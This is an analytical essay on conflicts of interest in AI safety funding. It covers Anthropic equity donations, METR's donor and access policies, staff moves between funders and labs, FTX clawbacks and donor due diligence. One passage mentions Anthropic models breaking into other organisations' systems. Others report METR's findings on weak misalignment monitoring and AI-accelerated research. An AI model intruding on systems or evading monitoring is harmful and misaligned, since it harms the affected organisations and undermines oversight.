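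Unrestricted grants over several years reduce grantees' fear of losing funding more than they reduce the funder's influence over who gets funded. An institute with three years of unconditional money can publish an unwelcome result in the first year and still have two years to find another funder. But the funder still chooses the grantees, and it gives up some of its power to stop bad work. A commitment to give long notice before leaving an area would provide some of the same protection while giving up less of that power. The shrimp charity's grant, for example, ran for about 18 months after Good Ventures announced its exit, which gave the charity time to find the Navigation Fund.

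*Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) recommends that companies fund organisations instead of individual researchers, which would make it harder for a company to build up the careers of scientists it likes. This would work better at a large university than at a five-person institute, where everyone knows whose work attracted the money.

A cap on one donor's share of a grantee's budget can shrink that budget considerably. If Coefficient Giving provided $1.6 million of an institute's $2 million budget, a 50% cap would limit its contribution to $400,000, the amount given by other donors. The budget would then fall to $800,000 unless the institute found new supporters. The cap would most hurt unpopular research with a single backer, which is often the research a more varied field needs. A gradual target, with matching grants to attract other donors, would do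 less damage.

The case for a strict cap on a donor's share of a grantee's budget is much stronger when the donor is a company whose models the grantee tests. The company has a direct interest in the results, and an institute that gets 10% of its budget from the company can afford to lose that money. Some organisations go further and refuse all money from AI companies and their staff.

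## Donations from AI companies and their staff

Until 2026, AI company staff held most of their wealth in shares they could rarely sell, so nonprofits gave up fairly little by refusing their money. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion and made many of its 5,300 employees rich. Many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the nonprofits they might support still have a few months to decide what to accept.

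### Who controls the money

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth about $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press story on KSL. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the same pledge at about $38 billion. The founders had not promised more in between, but their shares had risen in value, and the shares could fall before the founders give them away. Each founder chooses when to give and to whom.

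Other employees can pledge shares too, and Anthropic matches them. It adds three shares for every one that early employees give, on up to half of their equity, and one for every one that later employees give, on up to a quarter. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion and the company's match could add about $53 billion.

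Some of these shares will go into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts in which donors give up ownership of the money but can still advise where it goes. The charity that runs the account formally decides, but it nearly always follows the donor's advice.

Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares, worth about $80 billion soon after the listing, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund gets another 2% of the company if the share price reaches 1.5 times the listing price. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic decides how to spend the money.

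The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held 26% of the company in October 2025. That stake was then worth about $130 billion, according to an AFP story in The New Indian Express. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* links to a headline that gives OpenAI's latest valuation as $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, a 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion, but OpenAI has sold new shares since October 2025, so the foundation's percentage has probably fallen.

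These arrangements carry different legal duties. An American private foundation must pay out at least 5% of its endowment each year and file a public tax return that lists its grants. A donor-advised fund has no minimum payout for each account, and the charity that runs it reports its grants without naming the donors who suggested them. A company-owned fund doesn't have to meet a minimum payout or report its grants publicly. Anthropic has said it will report on its fund's activities and won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but both promises are voluntary.

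| Money | Estimated value | Who chooses the recipients | Minimum payout | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | Each founder | None, unless they use a private foundation | Depends on how they give |
| Anthropic staff gifts and company match | $76 billion | Mostly the employees | None in a donor-advised fund | Grants, but not whose advice led to them |
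| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Anthropic | None | Voluntary |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion in October 2025 | The foundation's board | 5% a year only if it is legally a private foundation | Annual tax return |

Anthropic's fund would have to pay out about $4 billion a year if it were a private foundation. Its first announced commitment is $200 million for research on how AI affects workers. The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf told the Associated Press, in a story on Boston 25 News, that the plan was more an intention to act later than an action now. In the same story, Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of courting public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. But Anthropic gains little in tax from waiting, since it can claim a deduction only once the shares reach a public charity.

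Much of this money will go to global health, animal welfare and other causes. But AI risk research is a small field, so even a small share would greatly increase its funding. If employees gave it 1% of the $76 billion in a year, the field would receive $760 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s estimates imply that all the funders it lists gave about $570 million in 2025.

### When a reviewer's donors own the company

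The danger is that people whose wealth depends on a company become the main donors to the organisations that review it. Suppose an organisation that tests Anthropic's models has a budget of $20 million, and 200 Anthropic employees provide half of it by giving $50,000 each. The funding looks diverse because each employee supplies only a quarter of 1% of the budget, but all 200 own the same shares, so one damning review could upset them all at once.

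The organisation could lose money even if none of the donors minded its review. If they give a fixed number of shares each year, worth $10 million, and the review lowers the share price by 10%, their gifts shrink by $1 million. The organisation's staff would know this when they wrote the review.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. In February 2026 he acknowledged that many employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to potential reviewers, according to Transformer. He wanted reviewers to have no Anthropic shares and no other connections that could create a conflict of interest or appear to. He thought government agencies, the most obvious alternative, would be reluctant to comment publicly on one company's practices.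 Anthropic was still working out which organisations could qualify, though he thought there were credible candidates.

The policy is less strict than he was, and requires only that reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. On a narrow reading, the invented organisation above would pass, because it owns no shares and has only received gifts from people who do. A stricter rule would count expected donations as a financial interest and require reviewers to publish the percentage of their income that comes from Anthropic shareholders.

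Anthropic has not firmly committed to frequent outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking full public reviews of its risk reports. Review becomes compulsory when models reach a very high level of capability. Karnofsky's reason was that outside review was new and high-stakes, since an unreasonable reviewer would have a lot of credibility and Anthropic could not easily answer in public without revealing secrets. He conceded that the threshold should ideally have been somewhat lower.

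Company staff might also avoid funding reviewers and critics. Transformer quotes a prediction that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them", and called it reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and MIRI would get little from sales of Anthropic shares. Such choices about whom to fund would tilt the field even if nobody threatened to withdraw a grant. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) already describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement. But the employees don't all agree. Several people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it, and some of them may well give to groups their employers dislike.

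### METR's refusal

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems, and it has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In 2025 it was open to donations from individual AI company employees other than senior decision-makers, but wanted these gifts to make up less than half of its funding. That cap was generous, since few organisations could comfortably lose 49% of their income.

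METR says it now can't accept donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction, and that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its conflict policy gives the highest priority to the accuracy and impartiality of its company assessments. METR commits to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its report on the company concerned. Readers of the assessment will therefore see the disclosure, but METR still decides which conflicts it can't reduce.

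The words "at their direction" also cover an employee who advises a donor-advised fund to give to METR. A former employee with $50 million of Anthropic shares no longer counts as an employee, but has nearly the same interest in the share price as a current one. METR also takes money from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's. If company staff gave to such a fund and its managers chose METR, the gift would probably not be at the staff's direction. METR's *Why donate?* recommends a donation platform that passes on small online gifts in batches, which makes them harder to check, so METR probably has to rely on those donors to follow the rule.

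METR has attracted substantial funding while refusing this money. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR needs large sums partly because it competes for researchers with the companies it assesses, where salaries have risen steeply. The companies' success therefore makes it more expensive for METR to stay independent, and also creates the donors whose money METR turns down. A newer reviewer without METR's reputation might not be able to afford the same rule.

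### Other ways to weaken the link

In 2025, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main donors, moved their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. This matters for AI risk research because their money also funds groups that criticise or test Anthropic.

The transfer means they no longer profit personally from the shares, but they may still have an interest in the share price. If the nonprofit still holds the shares and will spend the proceeds on causes they care about, those causes will get more money when Anthropic does well. They have not publicly named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check whether it has sold the shares. Selling them and buying a broad mix of investments would mostly remove the interest in Anthropic's share price.

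Employees could also sell their shares before giving, or a charity could sell donated shares on the day it receives them. The second is usually easier, because a donor who sells first generally owes tax on the gain. Either way, the charity's existing money no longer depends on the company, though future gifts still do if its donors own more shares. Selling can also transfer voting rights from founders who care about safety to buyers who may care less. In 2024, after Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy but before he joined Anthropic, someone asked whether he was trying to have his wife's equity converted into cash. He answered that her shares carried important voting rights.

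In a pooled fund, managers rather than donors choose who receives the money. Coefficient Giving now runs funds for particular causes and seeks donors who can give over $250,000 a year, and Longview and the Astralis Foundation offer similar services. An employee who gives this way can't easily punish one organisation for a bad review. But if most of a pool's money came from Anthropic staff, its managers would have reason to avoid grants that might drive those donors away. The managers would also probably know many of them. A pool could publish how much of its money came from each company's staff, without naming anyone, so that grantees and readers could judge this risk.

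Under blind allocation, an intermediary would collect donations and distribute them without telling donors which organisations they had supported or telling organisations whose money they had received. This would stop a donor from rewarding or punishing a particular reviewer. But the field is so small that people would often guess, and everyone would still know roughly where the money came from. Complete secrecy would also prevent reviewers from properly disclosing their funding, so it would be better to publish the totals from each company and hide only the identities of individual donors.

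Public money from ordinary taxes does not depend on the wealth of AI companies. METR receives some public money from the UK AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. However, a government that wants a domestic AI company to succeed may not welcome bad news about that company.

A law can require reviews but leave the companies under review to pay for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that, from January 2028, will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. Because the developer commissions the audit, the auditor has an incentive to please it in order to be hired again. Illinois could remove that incentive by charging developers a fee and assigning auditors itself.

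| Remedy | Incentive it removes | Incentive it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse gifts from company staff | Fear of losing those donors | Need for the company's cooperation |
| Move shares to a nonprofit that keeps them | The owner's personal profit | The owner's wish for a larger giving budget |
| Sell the shares | Reliance of existing money on the share price | Hope of more gifts from people who still own shares |
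| Pooled fund | Pressure from a donor on one recipient | The managers' wish to keep their donors |
| Blind allocation | A donor's ability to reward or punish a recipient | Shared reliance on the company's success |
| Tax-funded reviews | Reliance on company wealth | The government's own interests |

Selling donated shares and pooling gifts work better together than separately. If an Anthropic employee gives stock to a pooled fund, and the fund sells it at once and spends the money over five years, a reviewer supported by the fund has little reason to worry about angering the employee or about next month's share price. These measures do not help the reviewer gain access to the company's offices.

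### Dependence on access

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell use of their models. METR describes the free tokens as significant. If a company stopped providing them, METR could presumably buy some ordinary use, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model or to records of how a company's own staff use AI. A company can end that access by declining the next request, and a rule on donations doesn't prevent this.

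For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using evidence that the public could not see. METR said it wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed. It also said that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. That statement is useful, but readers have to trust METR that it is true.

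In October 2026, METR published a review of how Anthropic's August risk report dealt with misalignment, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It doubted that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public, it also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

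This is good evidence that METR can depend on a company for access and still criticise it severely. An organisation mainly worried about keeping its access would be unlikely to volunteer that the secret evidence looked worse than the published evidence. There was also no obvious retaliation, as METR published another review of Anthropic two weeks later, though that work must have been well under way by October.

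Yet METR endorsed the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz wrote that the review questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR was probably right about the risk, but nobody can tell whether a reviewer that didn't need Anthropic's cooperation would have been harsher. A finding that forced Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model would be a much harder test of both organisations. One review is also little evidence about other reviewers. If companies quietly stopped inviting the harshest ones, the public would see reviews only from those still invited.

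Reviewers can also become involved in the work they assess. METR (2026) published two versions of its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, the second of which took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. The public gets a better report this way, and METR disclosed how the versions differed. But a reviewer may find it harder to criticise a report that includes its own suggestions.

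The limits of access were clearer in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow further progress. Anthropic said publishing the redacted material could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking some of the findings that most influenced METR. When a company withholds more evidence, the public has to rely more on the reviewer's character, so the reviewer's personal ties matter more.

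The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) attacks METR over such ties. It appeared after Anthropic invited METR to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. The article objects that METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, once lived with Dario Amodei, and that some METR staff have links to effective altruism or Oxford. Most of this is guilt by association. METR separated from Christiano's organisation in 2023, and having studied at Oxford is not a conflict of interest. The article also gives no example of these ties distorting an assessment.

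The Blaze missed a closer tie between METR and Anthropic. In 2023, Karnofsky worked with METR to develop and promote the idea of responsible scaling policies. He now helps run Anthropic's policy, and METR reviews the reports that Anthropic publishes under it. METR's reputation also depends somewhat on whether the idea works. The October review suggests that these ties have not made METR lenient, but METR's conflict disclosures should mention the collaboration.

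### From funder to company

Karnofsky began spending much of his time advising Anthropic on its scaling policy about a year after the company adopted it, and he joined full-time in January 2025. He led the February 2026 version, which dropped what many people had understood as a promise to stop developing AI whenever Anthropic could not keep the risks low, even if other companies continued. He had argued for the change for about a year.

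Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so his household would lose a lot of money if the company stopped. In 2024, a commenter guessed that he might be among the ten people with the most to lose personally from a pause in AI development. The conflict of interest is severe by Thompson's criteria.

Karnofsky's argument for the change may still be right. He thinks that if Anthropic stopped alone, its competitors would carry on and probably find it easier to hire and raise money. He also thought the old policy pressured staff to conclude that their models were safe, because any other answer would have ruined the company. He and METR had allowed for something like this in 2023, when METR suggested that companies might continue if others were creating unacceptable risks, provided they openly admitted that it was no longer safe to do so. Someone without his financial interest could have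 reached the same conclusion, and it would have been easier to trust.

Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. He had spent nearly seven years at the funder and led a team that examined its basic assumptions about AI. At Anthropic he helps design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. When he announced the move, he wrote that technology of the kind Anthropic was building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He had shown the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, but it seems too critical of Anthropic to be promotional.

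Moves like these put people who worry about AI risk where they can influence the most capable models. They can also affect grants, both before and after someone leaves. An investigator who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years has a reason not to fund its harshest critics, and after the move, former colleagues may be reluctant to annoy an old friend or boss. Coefficient Giving's disclosure rules cover former employers, and they should cover prospective ones too. US law bars federal executive branch officials from taking part in matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job, and a funder could adopt the same rule.

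### Whether safety staff should hold shares

Carlsmith's announcement started an argument about whether he should accept Anthropic shares. A critic thought refusing them was a basic precaution for anyone who might have to say a model was unsafe. The evidence on AI risk is usually ambiguous, so even an honourable person can find reasons to believe the answer that protects their savings. An Anthropic employee replied that his shares had hardly any effect on his judgement, and that he didn't remember thinking about them when he argued for things that would cost the company money. Another commenter pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt him.

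He made a stronger argument about other sources of bias, saying he worried more about his friends, his secure and prestigious job, and his wish to stay among people who know what is going on. An employee without shares would still have all of these and depend on the company for a salary. Refusing shares therefore probably won't make someone impartial, but that is a poor reason to add a large financial interest to the other sources of bias.

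Owning shares may make employees more persuasive inside the company when they argue for delaying a product, because they will lose money from the delay along with everyone else. Outside the company, it probably makes them less persuasive. Many people already suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, and these people are unlikely to work out which of an employee's statements are bad for the share price.

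Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. He thought the conflict of interest was real and could affect decisions as important as whether Anthropic should stop competing. But he also wanted to give money away, to be free to leave and fund his own projects, and to help his family. Wanting savings so that he wouldn't have to rely on a future employer is reasonable, but the value of these savings would depend on Anthropic.

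Pledging to donate shares reduces an employee's personal financial stake in the company, but she may still want the company to succeed so that she can give more away. Suppose an early employee has $2 million in Anthropic shares and pledges half of them. With the company's three-for-one match, she keeps $1 million and directs $4 million to charity. If the share price halves, she loses $500,000 of her own money and $2 million of the money she hoped to give away. If she joined Anthropic to do good, she might mind the second loss more.

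A company could pay its safety evaluators in cash instead of shares and keep their total pay level with their colleagues'. Carlsmith raised this possibility but was unsure what the best general rule would be. Without equal pay, losing shares would make safety jobs less attractive than jobs making AI more capable, especially to good researchers who care about both safety and money. Evaluators would still lose the company's matching of donated shares, unless it agreed to match cash gifts too.

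## Checking a donor's money and a grantee's record

A donor's money may not be the donor's to give, though worries about a donor's influence usually assume that it is. In 2022 many AI safety groups accepted grants from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, was secretly spending its customers' deposits. The New York Times counted more than $530 million in grants, investments and promised money from him and his colleagues to over 70 AI-related organisations. At least $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, which leaves about $30 million for the other organisations.

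Due diligence can examine whether the donor earned the money honestly, whether the association will do damage, and whether the recipient will use the money as stated. The answers to these questions can differ. In early 2022 a connection with Bankman-Fried looked like an advantage, although he was giving away other people's money. A group with repugnant opinions can disgrace its funder even if it spends the grant exactly as promised.

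The questions also need different evidence. To find out how a donor made the money, a charity needs accounts, the name of the company that will pay, and some idea of what the auditors examined. To judge whether an association will do damage, it has to read what the other party has published and talk to people who have dealt with them. Budgets, past work and later receipts help show whether a grantee does what it promised. A web search is quite good for checking a reputation, but it can't uncover a fraud that nobody has discovered.

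### How the Future Fund gave money away

Bankman-Fried made these grants mainly through the FTX Future Fund. It opened in February 2022 under Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI. The fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023).

Most of the Future Fund's AI grants came through "regrantors", part-time grantmakers with their own budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. The fund used them because large funders don't always know about the best opportunities, as leopold and Beckstead explained in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022). It began with 21 regrantors and soon had more than 100. A regrantor found a project and recommended a grant. The fund's staff then screened the grant, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually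 decided within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how good their choices were.

The *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| How the fund found the project | Grants and investments | Total | Number for AI | Total for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call, with over 1,700 applications | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
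| The fund's own staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |

The fund did not publish a list of its regrantors. Supporters of this secrecy thought applicants would flatter anyone known to control a budget. But a researcher who didn't already know a regrantor could hardly approach one, and the open call had lasted only three weeks. Regranting also risked the unilateralist's curse, because any one of 100 people could propose a grant that the rest would have refused. The main safeguard against this was a three-day screen.

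All of this screening was aimed at recipients. A researcher who got a grant through a regrantor they knew, from a fund run by someone they had heard good things about, probably gave little thought to FTX, the exchange behind it. Some FTX money also arrived through other funders, such as Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the Future Fund. People could therefore benefit from FTX without applying to it.

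### Broken promises and reclaimed gifts

On 10 November 2022 the Future Fund's team resigned. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they said they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many committed grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Grantees still waiting for their money had to find another funder, and those who had received it risked having to return it.

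When an American company goes bankrupt, the people who run its estate can reclaim some of the payments it made beforehand, which is often called a clawback. The main federal rule, section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code, covers the two years before the filing, and state laws can reach further back. The estate has to show either that the company made the payment to cheat its creditors, or that it was insolvent and received less than fair value in return.

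A gift is easy to claw back because the donor gets little or nothing in return. A recipient who took the money in good faith can keep it only to the extent that they gave value for it. The federal rule protects many ordinary gifts by individuals to charity, but not gifts by companies.

Anthropic was in a different position because FTX had bought shares in the company. The estate sold those shares to other investors, and Anthropic kept the original investment. Much smaller nonprofits got letters from lawyers, but Anthropic had nothing to repay, even though it had received by far the most from FTX of any AI organisation.

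The estate's lawyers drew up a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. They concluded that pursuing the very smallest would cost more than it recovered, although some recipients of less than $50,000 still received demands. By May 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing any of them.

Effective Ventures accounted for more than a third of that. Its two charities, one British and one American, housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects. They paid the estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4.2 million of this. About $750,000 of the American charity's share related to the Long-Term Future Fund. Effective Ventures said that all the money had come either from FTX or from donors who knew and approved of its use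 for the settlement, so new donors need not worry about paying FTX's creditors.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, also settled and returned all its FTX money. Outside the field, Stanford University agreed to return all of the roughly $5.5 million it had received (Pollard and Randles, 2023).

Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) promised to return its FTX grant before anyone forced it to. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said the $1.25 million belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the money aside until it was clear how to return it. ARC acknowledged that this was easier for it than for others because it still had most of the grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap.

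ARC also said it might reconsider if customers unexpectedly got all their money back, and it is debatable whether they did. According to McGrath (2025), the estate repaid customers at November 2022 prices, so they recovered the dollar value of their accounts but missed a large rise in cryptocurrency prices. A customer who had held bitcoin could reasonably say they had still lost money.

Lightcone Infrastructure had received about $4 million from FTX and had spent nearly all of it by the time FTX collapsed, mostly on offices for researchers and on two online forums. Lightcone says it offered FTX's estate a large share of its remaining assets, and that the estate refused without a counter-offer. In May 2024 the estate sued Lightcone and its legal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024).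 The estate also went to court for information about at least $6.5 million that FTX had sent to the Center for AI Safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023).

Lightcone had spent its grants promptly on the agreed work, as funders usually want, and this left it in a worse position than a grantee that had been slow to start.

### What a grantee could have found out

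Some people close to Bankman-Fried had distrusted him for years. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that in April 2018, four executives at Alameda Research, the trading firm he ran before he started FTX, asked him to resign. In a planning document, they accused him of misreporting numbers and said he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". When he refused, they left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. One former engineer told TIME that Alameda had no clear record of its trades and kept its own capital and its trading capital in one pool.

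TIME's sources say that Alameda co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to Beckstead, Holden Karnofsky and Will MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. In an email that TIME reviewed, someone complained that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as "rumor". MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions, citing an investigation then under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had reported on the dispute soon after FTX failed.

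None of the people who gave these warnings claims to have predicted the fraud, which prosecutors said began in 2019, after the revolt. Another employee who quit Alameda in early 2018 thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive, but remembered being paid fairly when he left and being free to tell recruits not to join. He had seen Alameda's poor bookkeeping, but was still astonished by how bad FTX's accounts were. FTX had audited statements and had satisfied major investors, so he had expected better.

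Those investors had far more money at stake than any grantee, and far better access. Paradigm wrote off $278 million and Sequoia $214 million, according to Ryan's *What the FTX Crash Means for VCs and Startups*. FTX had not hired its auditors to examine its internal controls, and the law did not require a private company to do so. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

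A five-person research institute had no realistic chance of discovering that FTX was misusing deposits. It could have asked what the auditors had checked and learned that they hadn't looked at controls, but auditors don't look at controls at many honest private companies either. It might also have found former Alameda staff willing to talk, which would have been more useful.

Suppose 2% of newly rich cryptocurrency donors are running a serious fraud, and that former colleagues give warnings like these about 60% of the fraudulent donors and 15% of the honest ones. A warning then raises the chance of fraud from 2% to about 7.5%. Most donors who attract warnings would still be honest, so a charity that refused them all would lose funding for a lot of good research. But a one-in-thirteen chance of having to repay a grant is reason enough to ask for accounts, talk to a lawyer and keep other sources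 of income.

### Whether trust replaced checks

Some of the most influential people in effective altruism heard the warnings about Bankman-Fried through personal ties that most grantees lacked. Those ties also seem to have made the warnings easier to dismiss. MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried since 2013 and had encouraged him to take a well-paid job and give the money away. A senior member of the movement said that some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of old disputes at the Centre for Effective Altruism. One early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged people from speaking out, especially those who wanted to work in the movement later.

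In 2019, the year Bankman-Fried left its board, the Centre for Effective Altruism looked into its relationship with Alameda. One person contacted in that inquiry said MacAskill had conducted part of it. If so, he had a conflict of interest by Thompson's definition, however fair he tried to be. Three years later, MacAskill replied "Very much so!" when Elon Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

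Friendship can't fully explain the misplaced trust in FTX, because Sequoia and Paradigm made the same mistake without it. Venture investors expect some of their companies to fail, and they lose only what they put in when one does. But a charity may have to return money it has already spent, and its name may stay attached to the donor. So a charity shouldn't treat professional investment as a substitute for its own checks. In 2022 many grantees probably assumed that the investors or the Future Fund's staff had looked into FTX, and the staff may have assumed the same about the investors and auditors.

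Trust within the network probably replaced some checks, although better checks might not have exposed the fraud. The clearest failure was that, as far as outsiders know, people who had heard serious warnings did not have anyone independent examine those warnings. Effective Ventures later hired the law firm Mintz, which interviewed dozens of people and found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures published no further details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so the public still can't tell how its leaders weighed the warnings.

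Effective Ventures has since made its donor checks more rigorous, rewritten its main policies and hired more in-house lawyers. In 2023 it also announced that its projects would become separate organisations. That should limit the damage from another bad donor, because a claim against one project would be less likely to disrupt the others.

### The offer to Nya Dagbladet's foundation

While the Future Fund was still making grants, the Future of Life Institute came close to funding a far-right publisher. In August 2022 its president, Max Tegmark, wrote to the editor of Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish online newspaper, that the institute had "approved a grant" of $100,000 to a foundation the newspaper was setting up. He said the institute would pay promptly once the foundation was registered. The money was for a media project on the institute's subjects, which include nuclear war and AI.

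VICE World News describes Nya Dagbladet as a fringe outlet that had published Holocaust revisionism and promoted "ethnopluralism", a racist doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. Before Sweden's election that September, one of its editors urged readers to support the neo-Nazi Nordic Resistance Movement.

The Future of Life Institute's first check had classified the newspaper as right-of-centre and critical of the establishment. The institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) gives two reasons for the error: the newspaper played down its extremism, and people now use labels such as "extremist" so loosely that the institute did not take them at face value. But the loose use of such labels is a reason to read the newspaper more carefully, which would not have been hard for Tegmark, who is Swedish.

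A later check found an endorsement of ethnopluralism. The institute says its own staff caught the problem and that it rejected the proposal in November. It never paid Nya Dagbladet anything. A Swedish website was the first to ask the institute about the grant, a month later on 15 December, and published its article on 13 January 2023. The Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo obtained the August letter from the local authorities that were registering the foundation.

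The institute argued that it had never offered the grant because it had not sent a contract. That argument is hard to reconcile with a letter that called the grant approved and promised prompt payment. The underlying fault was the order of the institute's seven steps, which had staff tell an applicant about an intended grant before they finished checking the applicant. As a result, the newspaper already had a signed letter from a famous physicist when the checks were finished.

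Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for Nya Dagbladet, and its website carried episodes of his podcast. When asked about nepotism, the institute replied that Shapiro had worked unpaid and that the proposal requested no money for him. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the grant was meant to enrich Shapiro, but a conflict of interest doesn't require payment, and a brother's connection to the newspaper may have made the paper look more respectable than it was. The institute did not report that Tegmark had withdrawn from the decision or that anyone independent had reviewed the decision, and Tegmark signed the letter himself.

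The institute has since changed the order of its checks. It now examines an organisation's staff and history before going further, unless it already knows the organisation well or the organisation is as safe as a major university. It also promised more internal review, with outside reviewers in some cases.

### Matching the check to the size of the gift

Even a large charity can't investigate every donor as a possible fraudster like Bankman-Fried. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, sets out a proportionate approach in *Chapter 2* (2011) of its guidance on protecting charities from harm. Charities needn't identify everyone who puts coins in a collection bucket, and they may accept anonymous gifts if they watch for anything suspicious. They should identify significant donors and, where reasonable, verify who they are and where their money came from. The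 Fundraising Regulator's *Responsibilities of those who govern charitable institutions* also requires checks in proportion to the size and nature of the gift.

The Commission gives one useful figure. Charities should report unverified or suspicious donations to it if they total £25,000 or more. It leaves most other thresholds to trustees. For a small institute that spends £300,000 a year and a large one that spends £10 million, these would be reasonable:

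| Check | Small institute | Large institute |
|---|---|---|
| Record the payment and any name given | Under £5,000 | Under £25,000 |
| Confirm who the donor is, search the public record and check sanctions lists | £5,000 to £25,000 | £25,000 to £250,000 |
| Investigate the source of the money | Over £25,000 | Over £250,000 |
| Who decides on the largest gifts | A trustee with no tie to the donor | A board committee, with legal advice |

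Some gifts deserve the full investigation whatever their size. The Commission's warning signs include a payment from an unfamiliar party on behalf of a known donor, a request to pass the money to someone else, and a condition that the charity later return the original sum. The law firm Birketts also lists donations in cryptocurrency. A serious warning from a former colleague should also prompt the full investigation.

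A full investigation could go like this:

1. Ask the donor how they made the money and exactly which person or company will pay.
2. Read the company's latest accounts and find out what the auditors examined.
3. Look for lawsuits and regulatory trouble, and speak to at least two people who have worked with the donor and no longer depend on them.
4. Ask a lawyer whether creditors could reclaim the gift and whether its conditions would limit the charity's independence.
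5. Have someone without a tie to the donor write down the risks and the reasons for the decision.

These checks might take the small institute two days and require a modest legal bill, which is a lot for a £26,000 donation but very little for one of £200,000. The institute could save time by sharing factual findings with other recipients of the same donor's money, as long as each made its own decision.

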